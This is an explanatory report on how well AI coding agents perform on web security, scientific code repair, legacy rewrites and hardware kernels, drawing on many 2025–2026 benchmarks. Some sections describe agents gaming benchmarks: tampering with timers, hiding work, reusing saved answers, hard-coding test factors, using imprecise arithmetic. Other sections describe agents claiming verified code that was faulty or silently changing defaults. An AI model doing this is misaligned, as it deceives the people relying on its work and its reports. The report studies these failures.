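On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct programs 81% of the time, but programs that were both correct and secure only 60% of the time, according to *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025). The researchers then had AI models write 40 new tasks with tests and exploits. On the new tasks, 83% of Sonnet 4.5's programs were correct, but only 36% were both correct and secure. Stricter exploits account for part of the drop in security. When the researchers generated new exploits for the original tasks, those exploits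 exposed more than twice as many insecure programs as the experts' exploits had.

Sonnet 4.5 passed functional tests about as often on larger, harder tasks as on smaller ones, but fewer of its programs were both correct and secure. On tasks with a single endpoint, an address where the back end accepts requests, 81% of its programs were correct and 36% were both correct and secure. On tasks with about five endpoints, those shares were 83% and 25%. More endpoints give an attacker more to try, and the larger tasks were also tested with exploits for more kinds of weakness.

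*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) tested whether security instructions help. Each run covered the 28 back ends in one Python framework, FastAPI or Flask. The table shows how many of the working programs were secure.

| Run | No security instructions | Requirements from a security knowledge base | Prompt written to match the exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to the model, FastAPI | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
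| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

Without security instructions, between a quarter and a third of the working programs were open to attack. Adding instructions raised the share of working programs that were secure in every run, but sometimes fewer programs worked. For the agent using Flask, the number that both worked and resisted attack fell from 18 to 16 or 15. With 28 tasks per run, differences this small could be chance. The prompt that matched the attacks is also unrealistic, since a customer does not know in advance which attacks will come.

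Security company Endor Labs reports a wider gap between function and security on other real-world coding tasks. In its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security in April 2026. In Codex, the same model scored 62.6% and 22.4%, so using Cursor instead raised the functional score by 22 points but the security score by less than two. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in such findings, but they agree in direction with the academic results.

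A customer who asks for a booking page rarely says how long a login should last or which requests the server should reject. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) notes that the agent's defaults then determine how secure the application is, often without anyone reading the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) adds that flaws can come from the overall design as well as from individual lines. For example, an application might hide the "delete" button from guests while its server still accepts a delete request from anyone. A test that only clicks through the pages would miss this flaw.

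### After the first version

Agents have nearly solved one routine job: building a small new application from a clear description, with popular tools and prepared services, so that most visible functions work. A customer who needs every function to work still has to test the application, and someone has to check its security separately.

Testing an agent-built application can take several rounds. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (November 2026) describes a database application of medium complexity built with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model with a test average of 78.65% on the *Vibe Code Bench* leaderboard. The tool reported at every step that it had verified its code, yet the application had design and programming errors. It worked satisfactorily after repeated testing and correction, which the study says non-developers can also do. This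 is a single case, but it shows why an agent's own report of success is not enough to establish that an application works.

Larger products take longer to finish, even when the code is written quickly. Malo and colleagues examined the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to replace 12 commercial programs, including Photoshop and Excel. In 12 days, contributors and their agents produced 2.6 million lines of code. According to the project's own plans, the median program is 50% ready for real work. These programs are far more ambitious than a booking system, so they are better evidence of the gap between a first version and a dependable product than of how well agents build routine software.

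The web-building scores don't measure maintenance, which is a separate skill. The agents build a new application from scratch and stop once they submit it, so they never have to add a feature to an older system, which Claude Code did at iximiuz Labs. Malo and colleagues cite research in which AI tools sped up development at first but led to a lasting rise in code complexity.

Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark that measures how well code holds up as agents keep extending it. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. GPT-6 Astra in Codex, at its highest effort setting, solved 69.4% of the stages when only the core requirements counted and 16.3% under the strictest standard. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code were 74.0% and 14.3%. The benchmark covers software in general, so it doesn't show whether a CRUD application would hold up better than other programs.

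## How well do agents handle scientific software?

Coding agents do well on scientific software when an existing program or known results define the right answer, but they are much less reliable when they must work out from the science what the program should do. In August 2026, the best agent completely solved just under half of a set of repair tasks in scientific code. The following month, newer models more than doubled the best score on a separate set of research tasks, so any estimate of how far agents lag soon goes out of date.

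### Why scientific code is hard to check

A web server should keep running when it receives malformed input, but a program that analyses research data should stop at the first sign of something unexpected, according to *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle. Otherwise the program may compute a plausible result from bad data. An agent that adds the error handling typical of web applications to such a program, like the unwanted error handling in Karpathy's nanochat, makes the program's errors harder to notice.

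Scientific software can have the same oracle problem as tax software, because researchers sometimes don't know the right answer in advance. As one remedy, Fred Hutch suggests writing a very slow but obviously correct version of a calculation and comparing the fast version with it.

A task from SWE-bench Science, the benchmark of 119 programming tasks introduced earlier, illustrates how little science a difficult repair may contain. It concerns dpdata, a Python library that converts data from simulations of atoms between file formats. Some files record the stress in a material, which is a force per unit of area. The programs that use the data need the virial, which is an energy. In the usual sign convention, the conversion is

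W = −Vσ,

where W is the virial, V the volume of the simulated cell and σ the stress.

Suppose the cell is a cube with sides of 4 ångströms and a volume of 64 cubic ångströms. The stress along one axis is −0.01 electronvolts per cubic ångström, where the minus sign means the material is being compressed. The virial along that axis is then 0.64 electronvolts. Two mistakes would produce a wrong value without crashing the program. Copying the stress straight into the virial field gives −0.01, which is 64 times too small and has the wrong sign. Omitting only the sign change gives −0.64, as if the material were being pulled apart.

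An agent could also multiply every stress by −64, which would pass any test that used this cell but fail for a cell of another size. Stress is a table of nine numbers, only six of which are independent, so some files list nine and others six. The name of the field varies too. Xu and colleagues require a repair that handles these variants. A materials scientist would know the formula, but most of the work is the ordinary job of finding every form the data can take.

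### Passing the visible tests and failing the task

To build each task, Xu and colleagues restored a public code repository to its state just before a fix or new feature, and removed the project's history so the agent could not look up the solution. The agent got the public tests, a description of the problem and the scientific definitions it needed. The hidden tests changed the size of the data, the order of the inputs or the boundary conditions, and checked for hard-coded answers such as the factor of −64.

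The 119 tasks come in three types. In the 52 issue-driven tasks, the agent repairs a known bug. In the 49 expert-exploratory tasks, it has to find out why a scientific calculation gives odd results. In the 18 engineering-integration tasks, it has to connect several modules so that a calculation works from start to finish. Chemistry, materials science, biology, biomedical engineering and physics account for 76 of the tasks, while six of the 20 fields have only one task each.

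The table shows the share of tasks that agents completely solved.

| Agent | Issue-driven | Expert-exploratory | Engineering-integration | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.5% | 65.3% | 27.8% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 57.1% | 44.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6% | 46.9% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 38.9% | 35.3% |
| Mean of eight agents | 22.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% | 32.5% |

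All eight agents did better on the expert-exploratory tasks, which require diagnosing an unexplained result, than on the known bugs. This is only a hint that a lack of scientific reasoning is not the main obstacle, because the task types draw on different repositories and nobody matched them for difficulty. The engineering column is the least certain because it covers only 18 tasks, of which Opus 5 solved five (27.8%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved eight (44.4%).

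Opus 5 scored 96.64% on the public tests, which corresponds to 115 of 119 tasks. The other agents' public scores also correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so an agent apparently passed either all of a task's public tests or none. Opus 5 completely solved 57 tasks, so at least 58 of its repairs passed every public test but failed at least one hidden test. A scientist who accepted every repair that passed the public tests would have accepted about as many incomplete repairs as complete ones.

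Agents seldom broke code that already worked. On average, 97.4% of the hidden tests that passed before Opus 5 changed the code still passed afterwards. Its repairs also made 68.6% of the failing tests pass. Repairs were usually partial, and it can be hard to tell a partial repair from a full one.

### Missing science or ordinary integration?

Xu and colleagues examined the failed attempts by hand and assigned each to one of four causes.

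| Cause of failure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair or poor integration | 21 | 21 | 211 |
| Wrong scientific knowledge or abstraction | 24 | 18 | 177 |
| Failure to generalise the science | 11 | 19 | 153 |
| Misguided search or surface repair | 2 | 13 | 98 |
| Total | 58 | 71 | 639 |

Opus 5 had four more failures in which its attempt did not run or could not be graded properly.

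In an incomplete repair, the agent corrects one part of the program but not the parts that depend on it. One task involves Satpy, a satellite-image program that has to correct the apparent position of tall clouds seen at an angle. Some parts of the program give the satellite's height in metres and others in kilometres. An agent could correct the units where the error appears but leave them inconsistent in another module.

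An agent makes an error of knowledge or abstraction when it misunderstands what the program's data represent. For example, Nilearn, a library for brain imaging, numbers each region of the brain. When the program transfers a map of the regions onto the brain's surface, one point may draw on several neighbouring samples. The program should give that point the most common label among them. Averaging would be reasonable for temperatures, but the average of regions 4 and 8 is region 6, which may be elsewhere in the brain.

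A repair fails to generalise when it is right for the visible case but doesn't apply the same principle to others. For example, pvlib calculates the sunlight available to solar panels, and must give the same answer for a given moment whether it is written in Berlin or New York time. A surface repair removes the symptom, such as a wrong number in a report, without finding where the number comes from.

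Integration failures are the largest group, at 211 of 639, or a third. DeepSeek V4 Flash accounts for 48 of them, and without it integration leads knowledge only narrowly, by 163 failures to 154. Knowledge and generalisation failures together number 330, or 52% of the total, so combining them would make science the main problem.

It seems more informative to group failures of generalisation and integration together, because in both the agent's repair made sense for the case in front of it but did not go far enough. These two causes account for 57% of all failures, 55% of Opus 5's and 56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In these cases the agent lacked thoroughness at least as much as knowledge of physics or biology. Knowledge still matters, since it is the largest single category of Opus 5's failures and that agent had almost stopped making surface repairs. Each failure also got only one label, even though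 some could fit more than one category. Mixing up metres and kilometres, for example, could count as a mistake of science or of software.

Older results on large research programs support the same conclusion. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) has 244 tasks from six widely used codebases, including PySCF for quantum chemistry and the Einstein Toolkit for simulating black holes and other objects with strong gravity. Experts removed purely engineering tasks and checked for tests that were too weak or rejected valid solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks, with 44.0% overall, 59.3% of the easy ones and 30.2% of the hard ones. The models tested are now a year old, so their mistakes are more informative than their scores.

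Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 found the relevant files in over 70% of tasks but solved only 44% and 37%, respectively, so locating the fault was not the main difficulty. Two failures were small errors of mathematics and physics in otherwise sound code. One attempt at an Einstein Toolkit module had the right overall structure but mishandled a limit and left out an absolute value. The simulation was accurate once the researchers corrected two lines. In quantum chemistry, an agent's repair failed to conserve the number of electrons when that number was odd.

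Results also varied widely between scientific programs. Opus 4.5 solved 67.6% of the tasks in Qiskit, a toolkit for quantum computing, but 19.6% of those in RDKit, which handles the structures of molecules. Duston and colleagues attribute the low figure to the three-dimensional reasoning that RDKit's tasks require. They attribute the difficulty of AMReX, which divides physical simulations into grids, to engineering. A typical AMReX repair involved five files that had to be consistent with one another, more than in any other program they counted. The kind of work a task requires seems to matter more than the subject's reputation for difficulty.

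### Does it help to explain the science?

If agents fail because they lack scientific knowledge, supplying it should help. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 91 tasks where they could separate the scientific guidance from the rest of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted these tasks with and without the guidance, which included principles, equations, expected properties of the result, diagnoses and suggested repairs. Without the guidance, the agents still had the code, the tests, the symptoms and the definitions needed to do the task.

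| | Complete success without guidance | Complete success with guidance | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.26% (33 tasks) | 31.87% (29 tasks) | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.48% (15 tasks) | 23.08% (21 tasks) | 3 | 9 |

Guidance appeared to hurt the stronger agent and help the weaker one, but Xu and colleagues did not establish statistical significance, and a simple calculation suggests that chance could explain both changes. If guidance had no effect, each task whose result changed would be equally likely to have improved or worsened. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would then occur about half the time among 20 such tasks, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time among 12. With guidance, the average share of hidden tests passed rose slightly for both agents, from 73.2% to 74.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from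 61.2% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The researchers found that guidance could plausibly do harm through anchoring, which means sticking too closely to the first explanation one receives. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures looked like this. For example, an agent told that the units caused an error may correct the units and stop, even if the coordinates are also wrong. The guidance also sometimes led the agent to change more of the program than necessary. In other cases, the guidance helped by supplying facts that the code did not contain, such as how a result should behave at an extreme value.

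The experiment rules out missing explanations as the main cause of failure, at least for these two agents. Even when given equations, diagnoses and repair strategies, GPT-5.6 Sol left 62 of the 91 tasks incomplete. The agents may already have known much of the science from their training, in which case the guidance added little. Either way, a scientist who wants a reliable repair will probably gain more from writing further tests than from writing a longer explanation.

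### From 30% to 68% in a few weeks

SWE-bench Science has no published results for the models that followed in September. Terminal-Bench-Science does, but most of its 70 tasks, which come from scientists' own research, require an analysis, a simulation or a proof rather than a repair to an existing program. In one, the agent has to work out how 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained, using satellite images and an expert's written rules. In another, it has to locate a real crack in a mechanical part using a computer model of that part. Task-specific tests check the files the agent produces.

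When the benchmark appeared in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led by succeeding in 30.0% of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 22.4%, according to Terminal-Bench, the project that runs it. Each agent attempted every task three times.

Those low scores were deliberate. Terminal-Bench's call for contributions set a target of only 10–20% task completion by the leading models at release. Researchers proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers accepted 70 after removing, among others, those that current agents already solved easily. A score of 30% is therefore weak evidence of how agents would perform on a scientist's everyday work, which includes many easier tasks.

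Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, at 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra gained 46 points over GPT-5.6 Sol in eight weeks and used about a quarter as many tokens. Both ran in Codex at the highest effort setting, so most of the gain probably comes from the model.

| Field | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
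|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 17.5% | 29.8% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 23.5% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 20.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Engineering sciences | 9 | 14.8% | 29.6% | 63.0% | 70.4% |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 31.4% | 25.5% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| All fields | 70 | 22.4% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 68.1% |

Both September models do best in the mathematical sciences. Some of those tasks require a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the result fits the hypothesis that agents do well where their work is easy to check. It doesn't fit well with the popular view that agents struggle in difficult subjects, because few kinds of software require more specialised knowledge than a research-level proof. The Earth and engineering figures are based on so few tasks that their ranking could easily change.

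Scores also depend on who runs the test. Claude Fable 5.1 has 40% on the public leaderboard, but Anthropic's own run gave it 52.6%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 64.6%, was lower than the leaderboard's. The leaderboard has no results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best current agents may well score higher. Contributors develop the tasks in public on GitHub, so later models could in principle have been trained on some of them.

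Science may not be a lasting weak point for agents, because their scores on scientific tasks are rising quickly. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on general terminal tasks, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 64.6% on scientific workflows, up from 22.4%. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so their score levels are not comparable. But the scientific score rose by about twice as many points, which would be unexpected if a lack of examples in public code were holding agents back. It is not known how the September models would perform on the hidden tests of SWE-bench Science.

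### Rewriting programs that already work

Agents have been most useful to scientists in modernising old research software, a job that neither benchmark covers well. Much of this software badly needs updating. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues cite a study of more than 9,000 published scripts in the statistical language R, 74% of which failed when researchers first ran them on a clean system. Small academic teams often write a program for a single paper and then lack the money and time to maintain it.

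OpenAI published that field report in July 2026, and its lead author and both corresponding authors work there. It describes eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, in the words of the people who carried them out. OpenAI staff contributed to three of them. The authors collected the cases after the work was done, without a common protocol, and did not reproduce every result. Five projects used Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code, according to OpenAI's summary of the report (2026). The cases can show that such work is possible, but not how often agents succeed, because a collection like this is unlikely to include many failures.

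The projects are still substantial. For example, MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments the immune system's T cells are likely to encounter. It depended on an old version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, so agents moved it to PyTorch, changing nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The previously released models loaded without changes, and their predictions matched the old ones within small tolerances.

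Another project rewrote STAR, a program that finds where RNA fragments belong on a genome, in Rust. The original had more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and nobody was actively maintaining it. The Rust version agreed with STAR on 99.8% to 99.9% of 10,000 fragments from yeast.

RustQC replaced 15 programs that check the quality of RNA data. It processed a dataset of 186 million fragments in just under 15 minutes, while the original programs took more than 15 and a half hours when run one after another. Its numerical results were equivalent to theirs. At that scale, even a 0.1% disagreement, about the rate in the STAR project, would affect some 186,000 fragments.

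In all three projects, the agent could check the new program by comparing its results with the old one's. A project on bayesm, an R package for statistical models, shows the limits of this method. Its contributors had agents rewrite part of the package in Rust, and the new version reproduced the original's results within limits fixed in advance. They then had the agents add statistical methods that the original package lacked, so there were no earlier results to compare against. The first versions of these methods gave plausible results but had faults, which the contributors found only through further checks, such as generating artificial data from known values and testing whether the program could recover those values.

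Agents also changed numerical defaults and skipped cases without warning. In the STAR project, people had to trace individual fragments through both programs to raise agreement above 90%. The checks could also be wrong. During the development of HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into genetic data, a faulty audit reported a problem that did not exist, and the agent changed correct code in response.

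OpenAI acknowledges that agents often sounded confident about work that contained clear errors, and that they could not reliably judge whether a result was scientifically valid. In seven of the eight projects, people spent much of their effort deciding what to compare and explaining discrepancies. HI.SIM, which simulates DNA data, was the exception. After one prompt, an agent built its own tests and cut the running time by 31% without changing a byte of the output. The goal was only to make the program faster, so checking the result meant comparing output files, which requires no knowledge of biology.

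Real data exposed faults and limits that small examples did not. Changes to hifiasm, which assembles genomes, reduced its running time by 25.1% on artificial data but by only 14.7% on data from a human chromosome. Many of RustQC's edge cases appeared only in full-sized public datasets.

AI companies recommend agents for the same kind of job. Anthropic says that agents working for hours on their own are well suited to rebuilding a numerical solver or translating a program from an old dialect of Fortran. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes moving 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The program, which simulates underground reservoirs, had no test suite or central documentation. This is Mistral's account of its own work, but it suggests that a program can be rewritten without existing tests, perhaps because engineers can still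 run the old version and compare results.

Easy rewrites also raise the question of who should maintain the new code. Users rely on undocumented behavior of the old program that only its maintainers may know, so even open-source software can depend on local knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that many similar rewrites could spread the few experts able to check them so thin that no version is checked well enough for research. In the MHCflurry project, the new code became the next release of the original package. STAR had no active maintainers to take over the work, so its replacement went to scverse, a consortium that maintains biology software.

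## How well do agents write code tied to particular hardware?

Agents that can run and measure their code usually write correct code for particular hardware, even though the subject is difficult. Making the code fast is harder. In tests published in November 2026, the best agents wrote faster code than widely used libraries for established processor features, but did not beat code that a chip designer had tuned by hand. Several models used the newest instructions poorly.

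To write code for particular hardware, a programmer needs expert knowledge of how the chip moves data and how many calculations it can do at once. Software that requires such expertise is often hard to check, but here a computer can check much of the result by comparing the code's output with that of a simple version and timing both. If ease of checking matters more than difficulty of subject, agents should do well here.

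### One loop on different chips

A kernel, in this field, is a small program that performs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on particular hardware. One of the simplest adds two lists of *n* numbers:

for each i from 0 to n − 1: out[i] = a[i] + b[i]

When a loop adds two lists of ten numbers pair by pair, a processor that follows it literally does ten additions, one after another. A vector instruction applies one operation to several numbers at once. Neon, a set of vector instructions for Arm processors, can add four pairs of 32-bit numbers at a time, so two instructions handle the first eight pairs. The programmer has to handle the last two separately. Code without this step works for lists of eight or twelve numbers but fails for ten.

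Compilers can sometimes produce vector instructions from an ordinary loop. For more control, programmers use intrinsics, functions that each stand for a particular instruction. The Neon intrinsic for four additions is `vaddq_f32`, and the Intel AVX intrinsic for eight is `_mm256_add_ps`.

A graphics processor (GPU) spreads the loop over thousands of threads, each of which adds one pair of numbers. Threads start in blocks of, say, 256, so a list of 1,000 numbers needs four blocks, and the last 24 threads must do nothing. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same addition for Huawei's Ascend chips. On those chips, the program must copy a piece of each list into local memory, add the pieces and copy the result back. The arithmetic is trivial on every chip, but the instructions for moving the data are mostly different.

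### Compile, check, time and revise

An agent usually starts from the plain loop. It rewrites the loop, compiles the new version, compares its output with the original's, times both and uses the results to choose the next change. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one tool for compiling code, one for testing and timing it on the real processor, and one for inspecting the compiler's machine instructions. Each agent could make up to 40 tool calls per kernel.

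Agents write correct kernels much more often when they can run the code. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on writing 210 kernels for an NVIDIA GPU. It got 41% right in one attempt without feedback, and 57% with five attempts. In Claude Code, where it could run and repair its kernels, it got 87% right. However, those correct kernels ran on average at only 0.78 times the speed of the existing ones.

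*Accelerate Bench* tests the same cycle on whole programs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, adapted 32 tasks from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions. An agent gets a working program and eight hours to make it faster on an ordinary processor. A private verifier then runs the result, mostly on new inputs. If the program is correct and faster than before, it earns

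1 − T/B,

where T is its running time and B is the original's. Cutting 100 seconds to 50 earns 0.5, and cutting it to 10 earns 0.9. An incorrect program earns nothing.

Of the 512 programs that 16 agents submitted, 472 (92%) were correct. The agents differed much more in speed, as these four show.

| Agent | Correct programs, of 32 | At least twice as fast, of 32 | Average running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
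| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 23 | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 | 22 | 59.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 28 | 13 | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 32 | 8 | 37.9% |

The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus 5.5's four failed runs. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the agents from other companies, saved 49.2%. Each agent tried each task only once, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Speed-ups in the benchmark also depended on the rest of the program and on how it was built and started. In one run on GROMACS, which simulates molecules, identical source code ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times its original speed, depending only on how the researchers built and started it. In a simulator of quantum circuits, delaying the loading of some libraries made the program only 1.01 times as fast. After another change often let the program run without those libraries, the same edit made it 6.4 times as fast. An agent working on a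 linear equation solver optimised a file that the program never used. It found the mistake by comparing the compiled programs, which were identical.

### Fast code that skips the work

A speed score can reward code that avoids the computation. Suppose a test runs the addition loop once to check the answer and then 100 times on the same lists to time it. A program that saved the first answer and returned it 100 times would look correct and extremely fast.

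Graders of *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the benchmark. The largest group, 259, calculated with less precise numbers than the task required and then converted the result back. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 moved work to a GPU queue that the timer did not measure, and 67 reused saved answers.

Whether lower precision counts as cheating depends on the rules. Wen and colleagues allowed errors of around 1%, partly so that models could use faster, less precise number formats. Anyone requesting such code would have to specify how much accuracy the application needs.

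Some generated programs only appear to use a new kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that call the standard routine they were supposed to replace, or run a new kernel and ignore its result. To catch these, Zang and colleagues run each program with and without its new kernel. If the output stays the same, the kernel did no useful work.

Hidden inputs and tests of the whole application make cheating harder. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the new kernel in a complete AI system and measures the speed and accuracy of the system's responses from separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. Liu and colleagues require complete output files and, in some tasks, a successful restart from a saved state. When they tried eight deliberately invalid programs across two tasks, all eight failed these checks.

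Even so, *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found some cheating among 453 kernels that had beaten a strict speed baseline and passed hidden tests. A review by two AI models led to six confirmed cases, about 1.3%.

### Common chips and rare ones

In 2025, models without tools did far worse on less common hardware than on NVIDIA GPUs. Wen and colleagues gave seven models 285 kernel tasks on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, each with its own programming language or library. The highest pass@1, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, was 52.6% on NVIDIA GPUs, 8.4% on TPUs and 2.5% on Ascend chips. The highest share of kernels that were both correct and faster than the standard PyTorch version was 26.0%, 7.7% and 1.1%, respectively.

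Most of the programs the models wrote for Ascend did not compile, typically because they called functions that don't exist. A single relevant example helped. GPT-4o solved none of the matrix multiplication tasks when the example in its prompt was an addition kernel, but 35.3% when it was a matrix multiplication kernel. The models evidently lacked knowledge of the platform more than understanding of the mathematics.

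*SimdBench* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in code that uses vector instructions. It tested 18 models on 136 tasks in five instruction sets. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving an average of 75.44% of tasks within five attempts. The main problem was faulty logic on the older Intel and Arm instruction sets, and names the compiler did not recognise on two newer sets. Correct vector code was often faster than an ordinary loop that the compiler had optimised.

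The more recent *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 106 standard vector and matrix routines, both on common x86 processors and on Kunpeng, an Arm-based processor. It also included 20 other kernels on Kunpeng and on the Sunway chips of a Chinese supercomputer. The table shows pass@1 for five of the models.

| Model | 106 routines, x86 | 106 routines, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Sunway |
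|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 67% | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 49% | 6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 21% | 21% | 0% |

The strongest models' code was no less correct on Kunpeng than on x86, while the two Chinese models in the table lost more than half their score. Sunway was harder for most models. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of public example code, but Sunway chips are also unusually hard to program because one control core has to direct 64 computing cores. The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

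Of Opus 4.7's correct routines, 52% ran faster than the tuned library on x86 and 32% ran faster than the one on Kunpeng. Multiplying by the pass rates suggests that about 38% of its x86 attempts and 24% of its Kunpeng attempts were both correct and faster than the library. On Sunway, 90% of its correct kernels ran faster than the reference, but the reference was plain, unoptimised code. A high speed score on a rare chip may therefore just mean that nobody had optimised the code before.

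The models in *CodegenBench* could not compile or run code. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, invented an Arm intrinsic called `svcmul_f64_z`, which follows the naming pattern for real ones. An agent would have seen the compiler reject it.

Zang and colleagues did give agents this feedback, on 110 operations and six hardware platforms. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 92% right on NVIDIA and between 83% and 96% on the other five. Weaker combinations of agent and model were less dependable. For example, Claude Code with the small model Qwen3.5-27B fell from 80% on NVIDIA to 23% on Iluvatar CoreX, another company's chip. All six platforms accept Triton, a common language for kernels, so the agents did not need a new language for each chip.

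Opus 4.6, the stronger agent, still needed more tokens and produced slower kernels on rare hardware. It used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on NVIDIA, partly because their compilers rejected code that NVIDIA's accepted. Its correct kernels ran at 0.86 times the reference speed on NVIDIA, but at only 0.18 times on one platform that the researchers do not name.

A common language can also serve as an intermediate step. In Ge, Shao and colleagues' *AscendCraft* (2026), a model first writes each kernel in a simpler language, then translates it for Huawei's chips in stages. Of the resulting kernels, 46.2% matched or beat PyTorch's standard speed.

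### When the chip itself is new

Hardware can be unfamiliar because it is new or because few people use it. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of newness with successive generations of Arm instructions. On SVE, an established vector set, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 wrote kernels that averaged 2.57 times the speed of those in ncnn, a library for running AI models on phones. Its kernels reached only 0.70 times the speed of six that Arm had tuned by hand.

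When agents greatly speed up existing code, the reason is often that the code was slow to begin with, more than the agent's skill. One reference kernel in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, was only 1.3 times as fast as a plain loop, and agents typically wrote versions six times as fast as the reference. Where the experts' code was already 25 to 29 times as fast as a plain loop, the agents' versions ran at 0.57 to 0.69 times the speed of the experts' code.

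Arm's newer SME2 instructions work on whole tiles of a matrix rather than on rows of numbers, so a fast program needs a different structure. The researchers asked agents to write the same six kernels for both generations and compared the speed of each with Arm's own code for that generation. A score of 1 means the agent's code ran as fast as Arm's.

| Model | Speed with older vector instructions | Speed with newer matrix instructions | Final programs that used matrix tiles |
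|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 5 of 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1 of 18 |

GLM-5.3 performed best with the older instructions but lost more than half its relative speed with the new ones. Opus 4.8 adopted the matrix tiles and kept up, though its results varied widely between runs. On one matrix multiplication, it reached 94% of the expert's speed, while Sonnet 4.6 kept to the older style and reached 6%. All the models could compile, test and time their code, so feedback alone was not enough to make every model change its design.

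Arm's documentation did not solve the problem either. With it, GPT-5.6 Luna's kernels on 20 SME2 tasks went from 8.3% to 13.0% of expert speed, but mainly because the agent went back to the familiar Neon instructions more often.

The gains on established hardware can still be useful. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 18 kernels for two language models running in llama.cpp. With them, the models processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast and generated text 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast, with no loss in how well they predicted text. Unlike llama.cpp's general code, these kernels suit only those two models.

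### Firmware without a device

Firmware, the software inside devices such as thermostats, is harder to check because its results may appear in a sensor or a motor rather than on a screen. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulator in which agents can change sensor readings, press virtual buttons and see how the device responds, and tested eight models on 598 tasks.

In one task, the firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second. The agent set a wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode. The program compiled and reported an ultraviolet level of zero, which is normal indoors. The agent found the mistake only when it set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the program still reported zero.

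Agents with only a compiler for feedback produced firmware that compiled in 99.7% of cases, but 19.9% of those programs failed when run, so about 80% worked. Letting agents read the running program's messages raised that share by only 0.9 percentage points, because the readings never changed, which misled agents into breaking almost as many programs as they fixed. Most of the improvement came from letting agents change the inputs as well, which raised the share of working programs to 89.1%.

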